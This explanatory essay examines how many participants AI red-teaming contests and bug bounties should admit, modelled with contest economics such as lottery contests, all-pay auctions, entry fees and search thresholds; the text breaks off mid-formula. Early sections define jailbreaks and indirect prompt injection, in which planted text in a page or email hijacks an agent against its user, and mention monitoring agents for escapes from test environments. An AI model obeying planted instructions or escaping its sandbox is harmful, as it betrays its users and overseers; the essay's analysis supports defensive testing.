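# How many participants a prize contest for finding flaws in AI systems should have

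## What these contests are and what they cost to run

In a prize contest for finding flaws in AI systems, a developer, a government institute or a company working for them pays outsiders to make an AI model misbehave, so that the developer can fix the weakness before someone exploits it. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run such contests since September 2024 on a website called the Arena. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Gray Swan's largest contest yet opened in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

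The organiser of such a contest has to decide how many entrants to admit. Each additional entrant is one more person or team looking for flaws, but also lowers the others' chances of winning, which may lead them to work less. Each one also makes the contest more expensive to run and judge. The best number of entrants depends on the size of these effects and on what the organiser wants from the contest.

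### Red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent to learn where it fails. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper on a filtering system for the company's Claude models, describes it as trying to break a system under experimental conditions to test its robustness. In a red-teaming competition, participants compete to develop new attacks against AI models and their defences, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

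A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer has set it to refuse. A narrow jailbreak works only for a specific question or context, while a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of prompts. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak.

Prompt injection uses crafted text to make an AI system disregard the instructions it is following. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file, and an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as a browser or a mail account) reads them while working for someone else. Unlike a person who types a jailbreak to get forbidden output, the agent's user is the victim of the attack and may never notice it.

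### Ranked contests and bounties

In a ranked contest, the organiser fixes a pool of money in advance and divides it according to results. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming Challenge of spring 2025 had a pool of $171,800, which the organisers divided into prizes for total breaks, quantity, speed and first breaks. A break is a submission that the judges accept as successful. A thousand more entrants would have reduced the average share without increasing the total prize money.

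A bug bounty is an offer to pay for valid reports of flaws. Usually, the company publishes what outsiders may test, then pays only the first person to send a valid and usable report of a given flaw (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, 2026). The bounty rules that Anthropic published in May 2026 for its software and infrastructure follow this pattern, and several vulnerabilities with one underlying cause earn a single payment. The organiser's prize bill therefore grows with the number of distinct flaws found, and single payments can be large. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 (Ticong, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, 2026).

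Some bounties have only one main prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first entrant with a universal jailbreak that cleared all five of the company's biosafety questions. As in a ranked contest, the organiser knows the size of the main prize in advance, but it pays that prize only if someone succeeds. It may also give small awards for partial results.

Organisers use the names loosely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection AI, calls a $300,000 event a "public bug bounty", while Kahn calls the same event a competition. The payment rule matters more than the name, because in a ranked contest a new entrant threatens everyone's winnings, while in a bounty they threaten only those of people looking for the same flaw.

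### Public and private programmes

A public programme is open to anyone who accepts its rules, while a private one is open only to people the organiser has chosen. OpenAI runs both. In March OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty for reports of hijacked agents, leaked proprietary information and evaded account restrictions. It excludes jailbreaks, which the company leaves to private campaigns. In July OpenAI (2026) turned its biology campaign into a standing private programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement.

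One reason to select entrants is to keep sensitive material secret. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions to test with and forbids them to share the questions. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's private arenas admit only vetted participants under non-disclosure agreements and sometimes use models without their safeguards.

The number of participants also depends on how many submissions the organiser can judge. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that Anthropic kept its programme invite-only so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. Reviewers' time limited the number of participants in that programme more than prize money did.

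Counts of invitees or members are a poor guide to how many people search for flaws. Kahn puts the Arena's community at about 15,000, based on participation in its Discord channel. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) that a three-week Arena contest on indirect prompt injection drew 464 participants. An invitee may never start, and even an entrant who registers and tries once is hardly an active searcher.

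### From attempt to payment

A contest costs money before anyone enters. For the indirect injection contest, Dziemian and colleagues designed 41 scenarios, each with an innocent task, a place for the attacker's text, a harmful action to aim for and criteria for success. They copied real open-source software projects for the coding scenarios and built small websites, such as booking systems, for agents that operate a screen. Gray Swan also attacks its own test environments, alone and with outside firms, to see whether an agent could escape from them. These set-up costs are the same for ten entrants as for ten thousand. Sponsors pay at least part of them. For Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), a contest on hacking with AI coding agents, industry partners funded platform development as well as prizes.

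Gray Swan registers only adults, excludes residents of five countries, and may check that it can lawfully send prize money to a winner abroad. In a private programme, somebody also has to read each application, collect the signed agreement and set up access. These costs arise for every entrant, however little they do afterwards.

An attempt is one try against the model. Each attempt uses inference, the computing needed to run the model. In some of the scenarios that Dziemian and colleagues built, a second language model simulates the agent's tools, so one attempt runs two models. Entrants seldom pay for this computing directly. At a small contest for visitors to the hacker convention DEF CON, Gray Swan charged nothing and allowed unlimited attempts, which left the cost with the company and its backers. Anthropic gives accepted participants free access to a copy of its model. OpenAI requires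 applicants to have a ChatGPT account already, which may leave part of the cost with those who pay for one. Someone must also monitor the agents during attempts for signs that one has broken out of its test environment.

Entrants send in their promising attempts for judging, and these are called submissions. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, entrants made about four attempts for every submission. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on each criterion, with 7 as the threshold. Most scenarios used both checks. Automated judging like this costs little per submission, though there may be tens of thousands of submissions.

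Bounties rely far more on people. Gal-Or and colleagues describe triage, the checking of incoming reports, as verifying the flaw, looking for duplicates, classifying its severity and writing back to the researcher. They add that poor or repeated reports take up this labour too, and that partly automated report-writing brings in more of them. OpenAI's own bounty teams do the triage. Anthropic promises to acknowledge each security report within three business days. It reserves the right to close false or merely theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools, but someone still has to open them.

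An entrant who thinks the automatic judge was wrong can appeal. Under the DEF CON rules, Gray Swan's staff and invited security experts reviewed contested submissions after the event. For the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge, the UK AI Security Institute supplied the human experts, so this step took up a government body's staff time.

The prize comes last. Gray Swan pays winners through the payment service Stripe once their total winnings exceed $100, and carries smaller sums over to later contests.

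The table sorts these costs by what makes them grow. In its symbols, the sponsors, developer and platform are one organiser, because shifting a cost between them does not eliminate it.

| Cost | Who usually bears it | What makes it grow | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | Sponsors or developer | Nothing in a ranked contest; valid findings in a bounty | *V* |
| Fixed set-up | Platform and sponsors | Number and realism of the scenarios | *F* |
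| Admission and support | Platform or developer | Number of entrants | *k* per entrant |
| Model inference | Developer or platform, sometimes the entrant | Attempts | part of *a* |
| Judging or triage | Platform or developer | Submissions | part of *a* |
| Appeals | Platform staff, outside experts or a public institute | Contested decisions | part of *a* |

The effort-linked cost, *a*, is the amount the organiser pays for each dollar of effort that entrants put in. Effort is the time and tools that entrants supply at their own expense. In the first bounty on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours, an average of over 16 hours each. At an illustrative $50 an hour, that is at least $150,000 of effort.

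### Four things an organiser may want

If 20 entrants would each work 20 hours, and doubling the number of entrants to 40 would cut that to 10 hours each, the total would be 400 hours either way. Which number is better depends on what the organiser wants.

An organiser may want as much total attacking effort as possible, to put the system under pressure or to gather data for training its defences. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, passed attack data to the developers for research on robustness. Fields of 20 and 40 are worth the same to this organiser, but the field of 40 costs more because the organiser has to admit and support 20 extra people.

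OpenAI's biology bounty has a narrower purpose, to learn whether anyone can defeat one predefined challenge. One success is enough to show that, so the chance of finding a given flaw is what matters. If an hour of work has the same chance of success whoever does it, the two fields again do equally well. If only someone who has already spent 15 hours searching can find the flaw, the field of 40 will miss it. If finding it takes an unusual background, the field of 40 is more likely to include someone who has one. Additional participants add less and less to the chance of success, even when they don't reduce the others' effort. Ten independent searchers with a one-in-ten chance each have a 65 per cent chance between them, and ten more raise that to 88 per cent.

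Another possible aim is to get the single best finding. Gray Swan's DEF CON contest had four prizes of $250 for qualities such as elegance and inventiveness, and an organiser who wants such findings cares little about the average entrant. A large field helps when results vary widely and nobody can predict who will do well. Kahn reports that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom an organiser inviting security engineers could easily have missed. *Crowdsourcing contests with entry cost* (Tian, Bi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the average quality of entries from the maximum for this reason. Earlier theorists cited in the paper favoured restricting entry to raise the average, but favoured free entry to raise the maximum where quality is uncertain enough. In the paper's model, the expected maximum rises with the number of contestants, but at best by smaller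 and smaller amounts, so unrestricted entry is never the best policy once each contestant costs the sponsor money.

The organiser may instead want coverage, meaning many distinct flaws. This is the natural aim of a public security bounty, where a second report of a known flaw only adds triage work. Four hundred hours from 40 people will probably cover more of the system than 400 hours from 20, if the 40 look in different places. If they all start with the same obvious places, the larger group will mostly produce duplicates.

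### Separable costs

For an organiser who values total effort, the simplest expression for the net benefit of a contest with *n* entrants is

*bX(n) − V − F − kn*

where *X(n)* is the total effort of *n* entrants in dollars, *b* is what one dollar of that effort is worth to the organiser, *V* is the prize, *F* is the fixed set-up cost and *k* is the headcount cost, which each further entrant adds. To take invented figures, let 100 entrants supply $90,000 of effort and let *b* be 3, so that the organiser values their work at $270,000. A prize of $100,000, set-up of $60,000 and headcount costs of $200 a person come to $180,000, which leaves $90,000. For a given prize, *V* and *F* are the same at every *n*. They help to decide whether the contest is worth holding at all, while the best number of entrants turns on *bX(n)* and *kn*.

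Costs of this form are separable because they depend only on the number of entrants, so one can calculate effort and cost independently. Using the formula means assuming that an entrant who tries a thousand times costs the organiser no more than one who tries once. It also means assuming that the prize and the set-up cost do not change with the number of entrants, and that a dollar of effort is worth the same whoever supplies it.

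The first assumption fits the contests that Tian and colleagues study. In those contests, the sponsor pays for advertising and evaluation, and each contestant submits one solution, so evaluation costs rise with the number of contestants. The assumption fits the Arena less well, because entrants may make many attempts there, and inference and judging costs rise with their effort.

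## Total effort when each entrant adds a fixed cost

To choose *n* with the net-benefit formula, an organiser has to know how total effort, *X(n)*, changes with *n*. Economists have long studied this question, mostly to understand lobbying, in which rival firms spend resources to win one favour from a government. Their standard model is the lottery contest, also called the Tullock contest after Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. Each entrant's chance of winning equals their share of total effort, so someone who supplies a tenth of the effort has a one-in-ten chance. The model suits contests in which extra effort helps but luck still matters. In the model, somebody always wins the prize, whereas a bounty can go unclaimed.

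### Effort in a lottery contest

Suppose that *n* equally able entrants compete for a prize *V*. One of them spends *x* dollars' worth of time and tools, and the others together spend *Y*. That entrant wins with probability *x/(x + Y)*, so his or her expected gain is

*V·x/(x + Y) − x*

One more dollar of effort raises the chance of winning by about *Y/(x + Y)²*. The entrant keeps working as long as this increase, multiplied by the prize, is worth more than a dollar, and stops where

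*V·Y/(x + Y)² = 1*

Equal entrants settle on equal effort, so *Y = (n − 1)x* and *x + Y = nx*. Putting these into the condition gives each entrant's effort:

*x = V(n − 1)/n²*

At this level nobody can gain by changing his or her own effort while the others keep to theirs, which is what economists mean by a Nash equilibrium. Total effort is *n* times as much:

*X(n) = V(n − 1)/n*

With a prize of $100,000, two entrants spend $25,000 each and $50,000 together. Ten spend only $9,000 each, but $90,000 together. Incentive dilution is strong here, yet a newcomer's own effort always outweighs what the others cut. Going from *n* to *n* + 1 entrants adds

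*V/(n(n + 1))*

to the total. The third entrant adds $16,667, the eleventh $909 and the hundred-and-first about $10. However many people enter, total effort stays below the prize. Two entrants already supply half of what an unlimited crowd would, as Cornes and Hartley (2002) point out in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*.

### The best number when each entrant costs *k*

A further entrant is worth admitting if the effort he or she adds, valued at *b* per dollar, exceeds the headcount cost *k*. The organiser should therefore keep admitting people while *bV/(n(n + 1))* is greater than *k*. The best number is the point where *n(n + 1)* reaches *bV/k*, which is close to

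*√(bV/k)*

As a base example, suppose the prize *V* is $100,000, *b* is 1 and *k* is $200. Then *bV/k* is 500, and its square root is 22.4. The 22nd entrant adds $216 of effort, which is more than the $200 fixed cost, but the 23rd adds only $198.

| Entrants | Effort each | Total effort | Headcount cost | Effort less headcount cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25,000 | $50,000 | $400 | $49,600 |
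| 10 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $2,000 | $88,000 |
| 22 | $4,339 | $95,455 | $4,400 | $91,055 |
| 44 | $2,221 | $97,727 | $8,800 | $88,927 |
| 100 | $990 | $99,000 | $20,000 | $79,000 |
| 464 | $215 | $99,784 | $92,800 | $6,984 |

The last row uses the number of participants in the Arena's indirect injection contest, 464. Compared with 22 entrants, they would supply about $4,300 more effort but cost $88,400 more to admit. Smaller departures from the optimum matter much less. An organiser who admits 10 people or 44 loses less than 4 per cent of the best result, so there is little point in estimating *k* to the dollar. Admitting only two people would lose far more than admitting 44.

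Because of the square root, the best number changes slowly. Quadrupling either the prize or the value of effort doubles it, and quadrupling the headcount cost to $800 halves it to 11. An organiser whose *b* is 1, the value used here to keep the arithmetic simple, should not hold the contest, because total effort is always worth less than the prize. If a dollar of effort is worth $3, the best number is 39, and the entrants' effort is worth about $292,300. That leaves $184,500 after the prize and headcount costs, before the organiser pays for set-up.

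Cornes and Hartley also consider contests in which effort has diminishing returns. In one version, an entrant's weight in the lottery is *x* raised to a power *r* below 1, so doubling effort less than doubles the weight. Total effort is then *rV(n − 1)/n*. With *r* at one half, the best number of entrants in the base example falls from 22 to 16, and those 16 put in only about $46,900 of effort in total. Entrants work less because extra effort brings them less, so the organiser gains less from each newcomer.

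Differences in ability also reduce effort, at least in small contests. If one of two entrants is three times as productive as the other, the pair spends $37,500 instead of $50,000, because the weaker one has little chance of winning and the stronger one faces little competition. In large contests with constant returns, this loss disappears because the less productive entrants stop working altogether. Cornes and Hartley's equations imply that someone half as productive as the leaders gives up once there are two leaders, and someone nine-tenths as productive gives up once there are ten. The organiser still pays *k* for everyone it admitted, including those who do no work.

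### How many would enter freely

So far the organiser has set the number of entrants. In an open contest, people decide for themselves, and they consider what they stand to gain. An entrant in the lottery contest wins *V/n* on average and spends *V(n − 1)/n²*, which leaves an expected surplus of

*V/n²*

Suppose that entering costs each person $50 before any work starts, perhaps for an hour spent registering and reading the rules. People keep entering as long as each entrant's surplus, *V/n²*, is at least $50. With the $100,000 prize, the surplus is $51.65 with 44 entrants and would be $49.38 with 45. So 44 people enter, which is twice the best number.

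Entrants don't take the organiser's $200 into account. They also ignore how their arrival lowers everyone else's winnings, so the surplus of the 44 nearly vanishes. Their effort and entry costs total $99,927, almost the whole prize. Cornes and Hartley prove that this holds generally when entry costs are low, even when entrants differ in ability.

Free entry can also bring in the right number of people, or too few. If *c* is an entrant's own cost of entering, the number who enter is close to *√(V/c)*, while the organiser wants *√(bV/k)*. The two agree when *c* equals *k/b*. In the base example, an organiser who values each dollar of effort at $4 would be content with free entry. If preparation cost each person $500, as it might for a contest on unfamiliar tools, only 14 would enter, too few for the organiser who wants 22.

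The figure of 44 rests on the assumption that people can see how many others have already entered. *Contests with Endogenous and Stochastic Entry* (Fu, Jiao and Lu, 2011) studies the case in which they cannot. A fixed pool of equally able people decide at the same moment whether to pay the entry cost. If all of them entered, the prize would not cover their costs, and nobody knows who will stay away. In equilibrium, each person enters with the same probability, and the expected gain from entering is zero, because more people would enter if they expected a profit and fewer would if they expected a loss.

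The expected prize payment must then equal what entrants spend on entering plus what they spend on effort. Fu and colleagues use this identity to derive a ceiling on total effort under any rule for picking the winner. Once the prize divided by the number of people invited is less than the entry cost, inviting more people lowers the ceiling, because each invitee enters less often and turnout becomes harder to predict. Sometimes nobody enters, and sometimes more people enter than the prize can support. With a $100,000 prize and an entry cost of $20,000, the ceiling is about $52,500 if the organiser invites six people and $49,100 if it invites 20. Their theorem rules out inviting more than six people but doesn't settle whether inviting fewer would be better.

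That is a reason to limit invitations when a contest is expensive to enter. With a $50 entry cost, the argument applies only to pools above 2,000 people, and the loss there is too small to matter. Turnout remains uncertain even in a very large pool. *The optimal entry fee-prize ratio in Tullock contests* (Jia and Sun, 2021) shows that as the pool grows without limit, the number of entrants approaches a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent rare events. In the base example with a $50 entry cost, the average is about 45 entrants, and roughly 19 contests in 20 would draw between 32 and 58.

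### Entry fees

An organiser who finds free entry too crowded could charge for admission. Fu and Lu (2006), in *Contest Design and Optimal Endogenous Entry*, give the organiser a fixed budget and let it either charge each entrant a fee, which goes into the prize, or pay each entrant a subsidy out of the prize money. Every entrant also bears a fixed cost *C* of taking part. An organiser who wants as much total effort as possible raises the fee until entrants just break even, and puts everything it collects into the prize. All the money then goes on effort or on participation costs, so

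*total effort = budget − nC*

Every entrant beyond the second reduces this total. Fu and Lu conclude that the best contest has exactly two entrants whenever taking part has a fixed cost, however small. Without that cost, any number of entrants from two upwards does equally well, provided the organiser sets the right fee for that number.

This result differs from the lottery contest without a fee, where more entrants always meant more effort, because a fee changes who keeps the surplus. Without a fee, two entrants keep $50,000 of the $100,000 prize between them, and the organiser can reduce that surplus only by admitting more competitors. With a fee, the organiser collects the surplus directly, so further entrants add only costs.

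A small field requires very large fees. With two entrants and a $50 participation cost, the organiser would charge each entrant $49,900 and offer a prize of $199,800. The two would together supply $99,900 of effort. Few security researchers would pay that fee for an even chance of winning, though the model assumes they do not mind the risk. With 22 entrants, a fee of only about $164 and a prize of about $103,600 would yield $98,900 of effort, compared with $95,455 without a fee. A modest fee would therefore capture most of the gain while keeping the field large. But it would discourage people who are unsure of their ability, whom the model leaves out because it assumes everyone is equally able.

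With constant returns to effort, subsidies are best only when taking part costs each entrant more than a quarter of the budget. If it cost $30,000 each, an organiser with $100,000 would do best to give each of the two entrants $10,000 and offer a prize of $80,000, and would get $40,000 of effort. Fu and Lu cite American defence contracting as an example, since the government pays part of the research costs of firms that compete for military orders. The nearest equivalent in AI red teaming is free access to the model, which lowers what an entrant has to spend to compete.

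Jia and Sun find that the best ratio of entry fee to prize can rise or fall as the pool of potential entrants grows.

### When the greatest effort always wins

How much an extra entrant adds also depends on how reliably the judging rewards effort. Fu and colleagues describe this with the same exponent *r* as before, now allowed to exceed 1. At *r* = 1 the contest is a lottery. As *r* rises, a small lead in effort brings a larger lead in the chance of winning, and in the limit the greatest effort wins for certain. With two entrants and *r* = 2, total effort already equals the whole prize, so an organiser who can judge that precisely gains nothing by adding more entrants. When entry is costly and uncertain, though, precise judging makes the competition harder, which leaves entrants less to gain, and fewer of them enter. Fu and colleagues find that noisier judging can then produce more total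 effort.

The limiting case is the all-pay auction, in which every entrant bears the cost of their effort and the one who makes the most effort wins the prize. *The all-pay auction with complete information* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1996) reports that economists widely use it to model lobbying, political contests and research races.

No entrant in such a contest can settle on one level of effort, because a rival who guessed it could win by spending a dollar more. With two equal entrants, each instead picks an amount at random between zero and the prize's value, *V*, with every amount equally likely. Spending *x* against such a rival wins with probability *x/V*, so the expected prize is *x*. Each entrant therefore breaks even on average at any amount in that range and has no reason to change. Each spends *V*/2 on average, so together they spend *V* on average.

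With more entrants, each holds back more often, just enough that an entrant who spends *x* still has an *x/V* chance of beating all the others. Each entrant wins one time in *n* and so collects *V/n* on average. Since entrants still break even, each also spends *V/n* on average, and the average total is again *V*. The total in a single contest can be higher or lower because the amounts are random.

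In the base example, two entrants would thus together supply $100,000 of effort on average, as would 22 or 464. A third entrant would add $200 of headcount cost without increasing the average total effort. This result assumes that entrants are equal and know it.

### Excluding a strong entrant

When entrants differ, an organiser may do better without the strongest of them. *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, describes this result, which Baye, Kovenock and de Vries published in 1993. They derived a formula for the seller's expected revenue in an all-pay auction and found that excluding the bidder who values the prize most sometimes increases it. They were studying politicians who narrow the field of lobbyists.

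An example with three invented entrants shows how this happens. Winning is worth $200,000 to Ana, who expects a job offer as well as the prize money. It is worth $100,000 to Ben and $90,000 to Cleo, who would lose a tenth of the prize to tax. Ben will never spend more than $100,000, so Ana could guarantee a win by spending that much. She instead picks a random amount between zero and $100,000, and spends $50,000 on average. Ben's chances are so poor that he stays out half the time, and he spends $25,000 on average, counting the times he stays out. Cleo does not compete, so total effort averages $75,000.

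Without Ana, Ben and Cleo are nearly equal. Ben spends $45,000 on average and Cleo $40,500. The total rises to $85,500 because Ana's presence had reduced the other two's spending by more than she spent herself.

The same exclusion would be a bad mistake in a lottery contest. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (Thach, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard solution for entrants who value the prize differently. With *p* active entrants, total effort is *p* − 1 divided by the sum of 1/*v*, where *v* is what winning is worth to each entrant. Ana, Ben and Cleo all compete and together supply about $76,600 of effort. Without Ana, the total falls to $47,400. Weaker entrants keep trying against a strong one because luck always gives them some chance of winning.

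Red-teaming contests probably fall between these two models. A leaderboard that counts breaks over several weeks rewards persistence fairly reliably, while winning a prize for the first break of a new model depends much more on luck. An organiser would need to be sure of its judging before turning away its best attacker. It would also lose any flaws that only that person could find, and measuring effort in dollars does not count that loss.

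### The case for two entrants

Several studies of research contests, in which a buyer offers a prize for the best innovation, conclude that two competitors are enough. Fu and Lu describe a scheme from Fullerton and McAfee (1999) in which candidates bid for places in the contest through an all-pay auction, and the two highest bidders enter. Fu and colleagues group that paper with Che and Gale (2003) and others as work on how to choose competitors of the right type, usually two, from unequal candidates.

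An auction for places helps the buyer select strong candidates, who expect to gain more from the contest and can bid more to enter it. Bids also work like entry fees, taking back surplus that entrants in a small field would otherwise keep. Both effects make a field of two attractive, for the reasons shown in Fu and Lu's model. Without an auction or a fee, the organiser of a lottery contest would have to offer $100,000 to get $50,000 of effort from two entrants, but only about $52,400 to get the same effort from 22.

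Competing to develop a jet engine or a weapon also costs more than competing to find jailbreaks. A firm has to build a laboratory or a prototype, and the buyer ends up paying for it through the prize, so adding a third competitor may cost the buyer millions. A red-teaming entrant needs only a computer and some spare time.

The argument for two entrants is stronger when the organiser cares about the effort of the hardest-working entrant rather than the total. In a lottery contest, each person's effort is greatest with two entrants, at a quarter of the prize. In an all-pay auction between equals, the expected effort of the hardest-working entrant is *Vn/(2n − 1)*, or about $66,700 with two entrants and $51,200 with 22. Fu and Lu also find that two entrants maximise both individual and total effort in contests with fees.

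The preprint *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats the two aims separately for a contest in which each entrant knows only their own ability. The organiser admits the most able of a given number of registrants and divides a fixed budget into prizes, which go to the entrants in order of effort. In this model, the greatest individual effort again comes from admitting two entrants and offering a single prize, because each additional rival lowers what everyone can expect to win.

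For total effort, by contrast, if effort has constant costs, Liu and colleagues recommend a shortlist that grows in proportion to the number of registrants, with equal prizes for everyone on it except the one who tries least. The best proportion depends on how ability is distributed, but with many registrants it never exceeds 31.6 per cent. With 1,000 registrants, the organiser would shortlist at most about 316 people and, at that maximum, split a $100,000 budget into 315 prizes of about $317.

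There is reason to doubt this second result. Liu and colleagues also claim that, with a fixed budget, their best shortlist raises total effort in proportion to the number of registrants. But entrants can always do nothing and lose nothing, so as a group they will not on average spend more than the budget they compete for. Since the model also limits ability, a fixed budget limits total effort, however many people register. The 31.6 per cent comes from the same model of entrants' behaviour, so it is a weak basis for setting a quota. The preference for two when individual effort matters is safer because the simpler calculations above support it independently.

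Both results also assume that, before the contest, the organiser can rank people correctly from competition records and CVs. That might work for professional bug hunters with a public history, but not for outsiders like the Arena's Melbourne lawyer.

### Spreading one crowd over several targets

An AI contest often has many targets, such as several models or dozens of scenarios, and entrants choose where to work. Thach and colleagues model this choice for crowdsourcing platforms, where many contests run at once, each with its own prize. In their model, workers first pick a contest and then compete against the others who picked it.

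In the simplest case, workers are identical, every contest has the same prize *v*, and each worker enters one contest. Each worker in a contest with *c* workers gets a surplus of *v/c²*, so workers leave crowded contests for emptier ones until no two contests differ by more than one worker. If there are at least twice as many workers as contests, this even spread also produces the most total effort of any assignment, so the organiser doesn't need to direct workers to particular contests.

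With fewer workers, effort is lost. If 12 people choose among ten contests, eight contests attract one person each, who wins without trying, and only the other two have any competition. Total effort then equals one prize. It would be three times as much if the organiser paired the same people up in six contests. With ten people or fewer, everyone finds an empty contest and total effort is zero, so an organiser who guaranteed a prize for every target would pay those who entered and get no effort in return.

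The base example changes considerably when the organiser divides its prize. Suppose that $100,000 is split equally over *m* targets and the entrants spread out evenly. Total effort is then

*V(1 − m/n)*

instead of *V(1 − 1/n)*. With ten targets, 22 entrants supply only about $55,000, since most targets have just two people working on them. The best number of entrants rises to about *√(mbV/k)*, which for ten targets is 70, or seven on each. These 70 supply $85,714 of effort and cost $14,000 in headcount. Dividing the prize among more targets therefore calls for a larger crowd overall but a smaller one at each target. The organiser gives up some total effort in exchange for having people look in ten places.

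Prizes can also influence which target entrants choose. If one target offers $40,000 and another $10,000, entrants will move until the surplus is the same at both. The first target then has only twice as many entrants, despite offering four times as much money, because each newcomer makes it less appealing.

Thach and colleagues used simulated workers to test less simple cases. When workers differed only in how much they valued winning, letting them choose their own contests produced nearly as much total effort as the best possible assignment. With ten workers and three contests, median total effort was 32.6 in the simulation's units, against a maximum of 32.9. The median rose to 45.3 with 30 workers and 49.9 with 60, so six times as many workers produced about 50% more effort.

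Self-selection did worse when workers also differed in productivity and in the cost of their effort. A language model then wrote a scoring rule for ordering the contests recommended to each worker. Following its recommendations raised the median from 28.5 to 33.7 with ten workers, and from 67.4 to 73.4 with 60. So an organiser with a small, varied group of contestants has more to gain from suggesting where people should look than one with a large group, though no one has yet tried these recommendations on real contestants.

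## The chance of finding a flaw as more searchers are invited

An organiser who wants to know whether anyone can break a system is better off with twenty independent searchers than ten, but only if the first ten search just as they would have without the others. People who expect more rivals may decide that searching isn't worth the effort. *Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) studies that decision in a model intended for patent races and open scientific problems as well as bug bounties.

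### Deciding whether to search

In the model, an organiser invites *n* people to look for one flaw and offers a prize *V*. Each invitee knows their own search cost but only the distribution of the others' costs. A low cost represents high ability. Invitees choose only whether to search. Anyone who searches bears the full cost and finds the flaw with probability *q*, independently of everyone else. If several people find it, the organiser gives the prize to one of them at random.

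Gersbach and colleagues defend the yes-or-no choice by arguing that many searches have a large fixed cost and that people who start often search as hard as they can. Their argument fits a bounty for a universal jailbreak, where an entrant may need weeks to learn a model's defences. It fits the Arena less well, because anyone there can try a prompt in a minute.

In equilibrium, people search only if their cost is below some threshold *c*, which is the same for everyone. Let *F(c)* be the probability that a person's cost is below the threshold. Then *nF(c)* invitees search on average, each invitee finds the flaw with probability *qF(c)*, and the chance that at least one of them finds it is

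*P = 1 − (1 − qF(c))ⁿ*

Exactly one searcher wins whenever anyone finds the flaw, and all searchers have the same chance of being that person. A searcher's chance of winning is therefore *P* divided by the expected number of searchers. At the threshold, the expected prize just covers the cost of the search:

*c = V·P/(nF(c))*

With more invitees, each searcher is less likely to win, so the threshold falls and a smaller proportion of people search. The chance that someone finds a flaw may rise or fall, depending on whether the larger number of invitees outweighs the smaller proportion who search.

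### When extra invitations lower the chance

In one numerical example from *Crowdsearch*, the prize is 1, costs lie between 0 and 1, and most people's costs are close to 1. Everyone who searches finds the flaw. The table shows the results, with each invitee's chance of searching calculated from the equilibrium condition.

| Invitees | Cost threshold | Chance that an invitee searches | Chance that someone finds the flaw |
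|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.915 | 17.0% | 0.311 |
| 3 | 0.895 | 10.9% | 0.292 |
| 4 | 0.883 | 8.3% | 0.292 |
| 5 | 0.874 | 6.7% | 0.295 |
| 6 | 0.867 | 5.7% | 0.299 |

Many people have costs close to the threshold, so a small fall in the threshold deters a large share of them. Going from two invitees to four cuts each one's chance of searching by slightly more than half, and the chance of success falls. It then recovers slowly as more people are invited. Solving the same equations for larger groups shows that the organiser needs at least nine invitees to do better than with two. A single invitee would do best, because with no rivals and a prize that covers even the highest possible cost, that person would always search and always find the flaw.

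This case is unusual because the flaw is easy to find for anyone who looks and the prize is large compared with the cost of looking. In a second example, costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the prize is almost 2. The chance of success also falls, but only from 0.9999 with two invitees to 0.9923 with four, a difference too small for an organiser to notice.

When a flaw is hard enough to find, meaning *q* is low enough, every further invitee raises the chance of success, whatever the prize, so the dip cannot occur. Gersbach and colleagues prove this under a mild condition on costs. A rival who will probably find nothing does little to discourage others from searching. How low *q* has to be depends on the spread of costs. Under their condition, the limit is about 0.09 for the costs in the table and about 0.7 for costs that range evenly from 0 to 1. Developers usually run contests after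 removing the flaws that everyone can find, so an extra invitation will seldom lower the chance of success and is more likely to raise it very slightly.

The same rivalry affects the choice of whom to invite. Suppose the organiser in the table has two invitees and also pays an expert to search. The expert finds the flaw 11 per cent of the time and can win the prize like anyone else. The chance of success falls from 0.311 to 0.292, because discouraging the other two lowers it by more than the expert's own search raises it. A better expert would raise the chance of success. Gersbach and colleagues likewise find that inviting only people with a good record can help or hurt.

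### Why a large crowd may still fail

In a third example, the number of searchers grows. The prize is again 1, search costs are spread evenly from 1/4 to 5/4, and each searcher has a 1/2 chance of finding the flaw. If the prize is $100,000, a search costs between $25,000 and $125,000 in time and tools.

| Invitees | Expected searchers | Chance that someone finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.28 | 0.484 |
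| 100 | 2.67 | 0.740 |
| 1,000 | 3.12 | 0.790 |
| 2,000 | 3.15 | 0.794 |
| No limit | 3.19 | 0.797 |

However many people the organiser invites, only about three of them are expected to search, and about one time in five none of them finds the flaw. As the crowd grows, the threshold falls towards the lowest possible cost, which is $25,000 here. In the limit, the few who still search only just break even, so their combined costs equal the prize money that the organiser expects to pay. If *s* is the expected number of searchers and *c₀* the lowest cost, then

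*s·c₀ = V(1 − e^(−qs))*

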